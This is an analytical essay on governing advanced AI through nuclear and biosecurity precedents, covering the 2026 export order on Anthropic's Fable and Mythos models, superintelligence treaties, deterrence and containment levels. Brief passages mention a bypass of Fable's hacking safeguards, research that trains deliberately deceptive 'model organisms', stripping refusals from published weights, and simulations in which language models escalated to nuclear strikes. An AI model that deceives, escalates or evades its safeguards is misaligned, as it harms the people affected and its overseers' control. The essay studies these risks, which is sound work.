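In June 2026 the American government applied a non-proliferation tool directly to AI models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

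Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards to keep users from its most powerful hacking abilities. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one instance and that users could get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 law as the most likely authority for it. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never before used it to close off a model to every foreigner in the world.

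The episode tests some of the conditions for supply limits. Because Anthropic ran the models for its customers and had not published their weights, it could withdraw them within hours of receiving the order, faster than any uranium exporter could recall its product. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have come too late. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order also left the same ability available from a competitor, a gap that a nuclear supplier group would try to prevent.

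The controls ended too soon to show whether they could slow the spread of an ability. The government lifted them on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Jeremy Kahn, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. He also recalled that American attempts to limit encryption software exports in the 1990s had largely failed.

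The larger effect may have been on later releases. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models that explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wide release in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a law authorizing it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June.

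The result has the power of a nuclear licence but little of its procedure. A reactor operator knows which standards it must meet, whereas the administration finished its framework in August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent and based on technical facts.

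### Treaties on superintelligence and the Manchester Compact

National export controls can't bind a foreign developer, which is one reason campaigners want a treaty on superintelligence. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, draws on the Baruch Plan and the later SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. It reads the Baruch Plan as a warning that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can still agree on limits. It recommends making the loss of authority easier for governments to accept.

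A treaty that banned superintelligence outright could have the same advantage as Oppenheimer's plan. If no country may train a model above a certain size, inspectors do not have to decide whether a very large training run was meant for medicine or for weapons. This makes a ban simpler to verify than a system of permitted uses, though not easier to negotiate. Inspectors would still have to find the chips and check how their owners used them, as Baker suggests. The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved, and a country that suspected cheating would have to decide whether to stay in the treaty while its rival moved ahead.

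SALT is only a partial precedent for a ban on superintelligence. It capped missile launchers that both sides already had in large numbers, and each side could count the other's by satellite. A superintelligence ban would forbid something nobody had built, and if the ban worked, nobody would see its main benefit, avoiding a loss of control.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a looser agreement on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Burnham wants countries to accept four guardrails:

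- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham did not compare the compact with nuclear agreements. The compact's second and third guardrails resemble plant safety rules, and only the last touches on non-proliferation. The announcement includes no limits on chips and no international inspectors with a right of entry. These omissions may help bring in both the United States and China, which belong to the G20 and would probably resist a stronger agreement.

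Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Nuclear history suggests that providing such help is harder than offering it. According to Hatz's summary, Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A common form for reporting incidents would require little trust, but checking whether a leading model is safe might require access to its weights, its training methods and the tests it failed.

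## Arms races, secrecy and deterrence

A government needs some idea of what a rival will do next before it shares secrets with that rival. Much of what people expect governments to do about AI comes from the nuclear age, when the great powers raced to build nuclear weapons, spied on each other and then kept an uneasy peace by threatening mutual destruction. Each of these expectations depends on facts about nuclear weapons that may not be true of AI.

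### The Manhattan Project comparison

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the proposal as an example of a growing American belief that a race with China has already begun. They also quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

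The comparison implies that there is a definite thing to build, that the first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage, that a government can build it sooner by concentrating money and talent, and that a rival is already trying.

Wartime history supports the claim about money. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, finds that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the three years after September 1942, when the project gained strong political backing, as in the three years before. History supports the claim about a rival less well. Fear of a German bomb drove the American and British projects, yet Ord finds that the two countries apparently did very little spying on the German project until late in the war. The German project never came close to producing a weapon. Rendall and colleagues similarly doubt that China is yet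 set on racing to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it to start.

Many scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole. Hatz writes that Matthijs Maas and others do so mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. The value of a new missile depends largely on what rivals own, whereas software that reads X-rays helps patients whatever rivals have. They accept that countries could have an arms race in military uses of AI. According to Lawfare, the competition also has no finish line, because weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them, and digital technology is easier to copy.

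An intelligence explosion could give an AI race a permanent winner, because a lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could catch up. Whether this is possible depends on how far and how fast AI can improve itself, and the history of the atomic bomb is no evidence about that.

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is itself a risk. A government that hears its rival describe AI as a winner-takes-all contest has reason to spend more, share less and skip safety checks, which then seems to confirm the rival's fears. Ó hÉigeartaigh was running CSER at the time, so an early warning against the arms-race comparison came from one of the centres that grouped AI with nuclear war. AI companies would still compete for customers and investors if politicians never spoke of a race with China, so such talk is not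 the only cause of racing.

### How safety work can raise the risk

Developers in a race may also use safety research to go faster. In 2022 Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race by combining older models of nuclear arms races, in which countries weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, and patent races, in which there is a reward for finishing first but the winner is uncertain. Hatz reports their finding that investment in safety can increase the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

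An invented example shows how this can happen. Two developers can each launch a powerful system now or test it for another year. The first to launch wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If they launch at the same time, each has an even chance of being first. Only the first system affects the outcome. If it causes a disaster, neither developer gets the prize and each loses 200. An early launch has a 30% chance of disaster, and a tested launch has a 5% chance. Researchers then publish a safety method that cuts these risks to 10% and 2%. The table gives the average result for one developer.

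| | Before the safety method | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 37.5 | 45 |
| It launches early, rival waits | 10 | 70 |
| It waits, rival launches early | −60 | −20 |
| Both launch early | −25 | 25 |

Before the method is introduced, a developer that expects its rival to wait should wait too, since waiting yields 37.5 and launching early yields 10. If both wait, the chance of disaster is 5%. The method makes each kind of launch less than half as dangerous, but it also makes launching early the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore launch early, and the chance of disaster doubles to 10%.

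This happens only when the method reduces risk enough to encourage a rush but not enough to offset the danger of rushing. If an early launch had remained more than about 18% likely to end in disaster, both developers could still have waited. If its risk had fallen below 5%, even a rush would have been safer than the original situation. A binding rule that made both developers test for the extra year would have reduced the risk to 2%, so the example supports agreeing on timing, not doing less safety research. A developer with a two-year lead could test its system and still launch first, which fits another finding by Stafford and colleagues, that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

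The two columns also illustrate a dispute about AI races. The first is a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by waiting if it trusts the other to wait. The second is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by rushing although both would prefer that neither did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and Young, with the view that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing makes war and loss of control so likely that restraint serves each country's interest. If they are right, reliable evidence of the other side's actions could be enough to stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, governments would also need to penalise rushing or reward waiting.

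### Secrecy and spies

The physicist Leo Szilárd tried to prevent a nuclear arms race. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and passed his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. When news of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, became public in January 1939, he realised that other physicists would soon have the same idea. He meant to ask them to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. According to Ord, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

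Szilárd persuaded Fermi not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission and then started a project in the war office. Szilárd later stopped Fermi from publishing work on graphite, a material used in reactors, and stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb.

In 2015, Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts as an example of someone trying to reduce a technology's dangers before it existed. According to Hatz, she concluded that his campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success at best, though it probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. This is modest encouragement for people who want AI researchers to withhold dangerous results, because one determined person can change a profession's habits, even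 though secrecy won't hold for long once a discovery makes the next step obvious.

Secrecy can also give information away. In 1940 the Soviets noticed that the names of prominent physicists were disappearing from the journals and realised that the United States must be working on a bomb. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a report on the project. For the second release, it cut a sentence about a problem in reactors. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line and learned that the problem was important.

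Soviet spies learned much more. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's atomic research at about the time American scientists first saw the work. By one Soviet estimate, spies eventually supplied 10,000 typed pages. Historians often think this saved the Soviet programme one to two years. American officials had no idea of the scale. FAS's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* recounts that the American bomb project's internal history, written in 1944, expressed confidence that officials had prevented any substantial leak.

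Ord infers that even an AI company as secure as the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory would lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A company that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe only near the end of development would then have almost no lead to use for safety work. He therefore wants research on safety and control to proceed alongside the rest of development.

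In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also treats spies as formidable but draws a different conclusion. He urges American companies to tighten security quickly, because a healthy lead over China would leave time to get safety right.

The Soviet case partly supports both sides. The ideas leaked quickly, but the Soviet Union still tested its first bomb four years after the United States, partly because it was short of uranium and had to build an enormous industry. Similarly, someone who steals an AI training method still needs the chips to use it. But someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, which atomic spies could not steal. The history is therefore a better argument for guarding weights than for keeping research secret. In their study of the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe also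 point out that research secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

Ord admits that the Soviet Union was the only wartime power to spy so well, and that it could recruit idealistic communists in Western universities. He still expects spying to be effective. He suggests that belief in open technology might motivate people to leak AI research today.

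### From assured destruction to assured malfunction

Once both superpowers had the bomb, their strategists turned from keeping a lead to living without one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how each side came to rely on forces that could survive a first strike. By the 1960s this had developed into *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), which rests on four premises:

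1. Each side has enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other.
2. Enough of these weapons would survive a surprise attack, for example on submarines.
3. The victim would know who had attacked.
4. The victim would retaliate, and the attacker believes this and wants to avoid it.

It follows that neither side can gain by striking first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the importance of surviving weapons in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, I the cost of launching it, and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. An attack pays only if the value of victory exceeds

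(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If π, the chance of disarming the enemy, is 50%, victory must be worth more than 1,020 for an attack to be worthwhile. If π is 1%, victory must be worth more than 100,000. Submarines discourage attack by making π very small.

The same work finds no equivalent protection in a race to artificial general intelligence. The loser is too weak to strike back if the winner controls its AI, and suffers the disaster too if the winner loses control. Unlike in a nuclear standoff, a country in this model can't keep itself safe by waiting.

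Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments deter the race at an earlier stage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Its premises are roughly these:

1. A country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other, and a country that lost control of it could endanger them all.
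2. Rivals would notice a project to build it in time.
3. They could disable the project, starting with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, if necessary, going as far as bombing data centres.
4. They would rather do this than accept the outcome.

Any country that raced for superintelligence should therefore expect to lose its project. This is also an argument against an AI Manhattan Project, because rivals would know what to attack.

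People worried about loss of control had suggested using force before MAIM. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. MAIM gives the idea a name modelled on the nuclear doctrine of MAD, but the resemblance is loose, because states would threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid.

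### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Foreign governments cannot photograph a better algorithm by satellite, as they could a missile silo. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American policymakers in January 2025. Its developers had relied partly on improved algorithms and needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report, and may be spread across many laboratories.

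Arnold worries that the United States might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a real breakthrough. Spying could add to the tension, because an agent who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also expect a project to need months or years to go from automated research to superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. In the long run, they want inspections of data centres to replace some of the spying. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this plan is circular, because a government needs to see inside a rival's project to know when to threaten it, but can demand inspections only with a credible threat.

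Hendrycks has suggested treating an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help, as a red line. MIRI objects that a country could approach this line in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents have arguably already begun the process, and no one has bombed a data centre in response.

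Hendrycks and Khoja point out that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But an attack that blacks out a country happens on a particular day, whereas automation is gradual, so governments would have to agree on a threshold they could count, such as the number of chips in one place. MIRI recommends setting the threshold there, or at chip factories, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

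Even a well-timed attack might achieve little. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but the sabotage only slowed the projects down.

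Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that moving or hardening everything would take time that a racing country could not spare. They also say that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project, since a delay could leave time for negotiation. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage but a weaker defence of deterrence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well try. The threat deters such a country only if the attacker would also damage something else the country values.

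A threat of wider damage makes the problem more like nuclear war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM unfavourably with MAD, partly because a victim of sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this irrelevant, since fear of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur might be. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them. Either could threaten severe retaliation for an attack on its data centres, so nuclear deterrence might protect a country that races to develop AI.

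Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely the whole argument is to hold when China threatens an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China will then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. These are personal judgements, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect the strategy to fail.

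Some of the alternatives borrow a different part of Cold War strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make a country's AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war. Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer to keep AI projects vulnerable. Under MAD, the superpowers protected their weapons and left their cities exposed, so supporters of either approach can find a precedent. They disagree about whether a leading AI project is more like a submarine, which makes everyone safer when nobody can destroy it, or more like preparation for a first strike.

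### Sharing a lock with a rival

The Cold War also produced some cooperation on safety. American engineers developed *permissive action links*, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent for AI, "a safety technology that you would want your competitors to use".

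Ding's cases of nuclear cooperation, some of which failed, suggest that the more complex a safety technology is, the more trust rivals need to share it. Explaining the general idea of a coded lock reveals little about a warhead, but helping to fit one might reveal a great deal. Similarly, an American AI company would risk little by publishing a method for testing whether a model deceives its users, but helping a Chinese company apply it might expose how the American company's own models fail.

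Matheny's comparison also depends on a lock making a bomb harder to misuse without making it more powerful. Some AI safety methods, such as an alarm that detects the theft of model weights, are similar. But methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product and a better weapon. Sharing these methods could have the effect that Stafford and colleagues describe, unless the two sides also agree on when to launch.

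Simply exchanging warnings requires less trust. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could report serious AI incidents or the start of large training runs. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel will be useful only if each government quickly hears about incidents from its own companies and is willing to tell the other.

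Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump described an agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. An unwritten promise can still reassure a rival, but it will be hard to enforce because the two sides may remember it differently.

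### AI inside nuclear command

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can draw attention away from how AI might affect those weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) observes that researchers in the field had mostly studied military history for lessons about future AI and had neglected whether military AI could itself cause a catastrophe. Maas and his colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions. Autonomous weapons seemed to them unlikely to reach it soon, given their cost and the limits on production. AI in or around nuclear forces seemed considerably more dangerous.

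The most familiar fear is that a machine will launch nuclear missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders. The models chose peaceful actions most often, but all of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violence or even nuclear weapons. In a more recent study at King's College London, models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises.

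AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that such experiments reveal little about real policy, because no political leader would give up such an important decision. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and an American law calls for keeping a human in the loop. Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, since nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

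Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear state would hold back. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to help it retaliate even if its leaders were dead, and a weaker country that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might want something similar.

Even if a human always makes the decision, AI may affect what that person sees and how much time they have to think. The American military plans to connect its sensors and commanders through a network that uses AI to sort incoming information, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the plan includes nuclear command and communications. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. Hypersonic weapons, which can use AI to steer around sensors, could cut this to less than ten minutes. In that time, a president relying on AI-filtered warnings would have little chance to notice a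 mistake.

MAIM could make such a mistake more likely. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is so closely connected to military power that an attack on it might seem more serious than the attacker intended. If the same data centres served both AI research and nuclear command, a country could mistake a cyberattack on one of its training runs for an attempt to blind it before a first strike. One measure he lists for people who favour MAIM is building AI data centres in remote places, away from critical military infrastructure. That would be sensible even without MAIM, since a country needs its nuclear warning systems to keep working when its AI companies are attacked.

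## Biosecurity as a model: research pauses, containment levels and withheld information

Governments wrote most of the nuclear rules, but some of the best-known rules in biology began with scientists who stopped their own experiments before anyone was harmed. People who worry about AI have borrowed the voluntary pause from biology, along with an argument about creating dangers in order to study them, the practice of withholding some results, and graded containment. Containment had the most direct influence, because a leading AI company built its first safety policy around it.

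### Asilomar in 1975 and 2017

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment that might have put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria found in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out. Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers.

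About 140 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work and to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier work needed special rooms and equipment, and bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous pathogens, would have to wait.

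The agreement was voluntary. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned it into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants, so a university laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though most said they would. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s.

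Biologists had several advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of them depended on the same public funder, and nobody was selling a product yet. The pause was also short, with a meeting already planned to decide what should follow it.

AI researchers first followed the biologists to Asilomar in 2009, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a meeting there on the long-term future of the field. The organisers chose the site to recall the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Their panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, so the biological precedent appealed even to people who did not share the fears of the research centres that studied AI alongside other catastrophic risks.

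In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought together more than a hundred researchers, executives and scholars at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. It published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Two of them were that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that systems able to rapidly improve or copy themselves should be under strict control.

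The 2017 meeting kept the idea that researchers should act early and in public, but dropped the pause, the sorting of experiments by risk, and any link to a funder who could enforce the result. A biologist in 1976 could look up what kind of laboratory a planned experiment required, but an AI developer could not tell from the 23 principles whether the next training run was acceptable, because they called for strict control without describing any. The 90% rule probably encouraged this vagueness. Still, AI researchers in 2017 were not considering any single experiment as worrying as Berg's, and it was significant that people from rival companies agreed to take superintelligence seriously at all.

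In March 2023 the Institute did ask for a pause. Its open letter called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter cited human cloning and gain-of-function research as work that society had paused before. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. The companies were spending their investors' money, and any that paused alone would have fallen behind. A government could make such a pause legally binding, but it would then rely much more on inspectors and penalties, as in the nuclear proposals, than on the profession's restraint.

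### Creating a danger in order to study it

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. The public dispute about it began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people.

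Supporters said the experiments would show health officials which mutations to look for in wild birds. Critics replied that an accident might start the pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent, and that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. The American government suspended funding for similar work on flu and two coronaviruses in October 2014 and lifted the suspension in 2017, after adopting a new review procedure. President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

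The two sides gave very different estimates of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the safety records of American laboratories to estimate a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would catch the germ under study. They estimated that an infection with a flu virus of this kind would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Together, these figures give each laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier estimated that his own laboratory would cause less than one such event in 33 billion years. Even the low end of the first estimate is about three million times higher. These experts disagreed about a familiar family of viruses even with accident records to consult, so it is unsurprising that forecasters also disagree about AI.

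AI researchers do some work that resembles these experiments. Before a model's release, testers may remove its safeguards and push it to attempt a cyberattack to find the limits of its abilities. Other researchers train models to deceive people or pursue hidden goals, then check whether standard safety training removes the behavior. Some call these models "model organisms", biologists' term for animals, such as fruit flies and mice, that they use to study disease.

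Fouchier's experiment resembles training an AI model more than testing an existing one, because training creates a more capable system. Tests usually reveal abilities that the model already gained in ordinary training, so banning them would leave those abilities in place and unmeasured. Unlike Fouchier, who chose the trait he was adding, a developer may discover what a new model can do only after training it. Anyone who wanted to apply gain-of-function rules to AI would therefore have to begin with training, which is how the companies make their products.

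The comparison suits deliberately deceptive models better. Researchers can borrow a precaution from biology and use a model too limited to do much harm, just as the biologists of 1975 used weakened bacteria. However, a result from a weak model may not hold for a strong one. It is also worth asking of any such project, as critics did of flu research, whether a safer experiment would provide the same knowledge.

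### Information hazards

The flu experiments also raised the question of what to publish. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended publishing the two papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. It reversed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised versions, and journals published both papers in full by the end of June. Officials had found no practical way to give the details only to the scientists and health agencies that needed them.

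In a 2011 paper, Bostrom introduced a general term for such problems, *information hazards*, which are risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, or only an idea, such as Szilárd's chain reaction. Drawing attention to a danger can also be hazardous, even if all the facts are already public, because an attacker can learn from it which facts matter.

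Gregory Lewis and colleagues, several of them at FHI, applied the concept to biotechnology a few years later. They argued that biosecurity had focused on securing materials, while information was increasingly the greater danger. They advised scientists to look for hazards before starting a project, to weigh how much a result would help well-meaning and malicious people, and to disclose it in the way that favours the well-meaning.

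One of their cases shows a drawback of secrecy. In 2013 scientists in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, and withheld its genetic sequence because no antidote seemed to exist. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin worked against it. They might have found this out sooner if the sequence had been more widely available.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain when many people can make the same discovery. Suppose ten teams each obtain a result too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Teams can reduce it by consulting one another and letting the group's judgement override their own.

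OpenAI faced a similar choice in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young researchers had built and published a model of about the same size. The danger was much smaller than in biology, and critics accused the company of seeking publicity, but the episode made staged release a familiar option.

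In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at FHI, warned AI researchers against copying the publication rules of any one field. Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more depends on how easily defenders can fix the weakness. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, so security researchers usually tell the company first and the public later. Weaknesses in the human immune system can't be fixed that quickly, so biologists have more reason for secrecy. AI could be used to exploit both kinds of weakness. A model that finds software flaws also helps the people who fix them, but instructions for making a pathogen do little to help most of the people it could infect.

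Publishing a model's weights is closer to mailing a live culture to anyone who asks than to publishing a paper. Recipients can use the model and train it further to remove its refusals. Developers who still want to publish can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Evo 2's developers, who released the DNA model in 2025, left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. This approach requires developers to separate dangerous knowledge from the rest, which is easier with viral genomes than with programming, where the same skill is used to attack software and to repair it.

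### How biologists assign a germ to a level

Laboratories have four biosafety levels, and each adds precautions to the one below. The American system grew out of earlier work that included the recombinant DNA rules, and the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set it out in a manual. To choose a level, safety staff first consider how ill the germ makes people, how it spreads, and whether there is a vaccine or treatment. They then consider the planned work, since growing a germ in quantity is riskier than testing a patient's sample. Laboratories could run routine tests for the virus that causes COVID-19 at level 2, but needed level 3 to grow it.

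Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on this system in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It developed the policy with advice from ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR. The table compares the two systems.

| Level | Biosafety | AI Safety Levels in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that seldom make healthy adults ill. Staff wash their hands and can work at an open bench. | Models that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. No precautions. |
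| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as hepatitis B. Staff limit access and use ventilated cabinets for work that makes droplets. | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful. The company guards against opportunistic thieves and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. |
| 3 | Germs that can kill people who inhale them, such as tuberculosis. Air flows inwards and staff enter through two sets of doors. | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of autonomy. The company guards the weights against criminals and has experts try to misuse the model before release. |
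| 4 | Lethal germs that often have no treatment, such as Ebola. Staff wear pressurised suits or work through sealed cabinets. | Undefined, as were any higher levels. |

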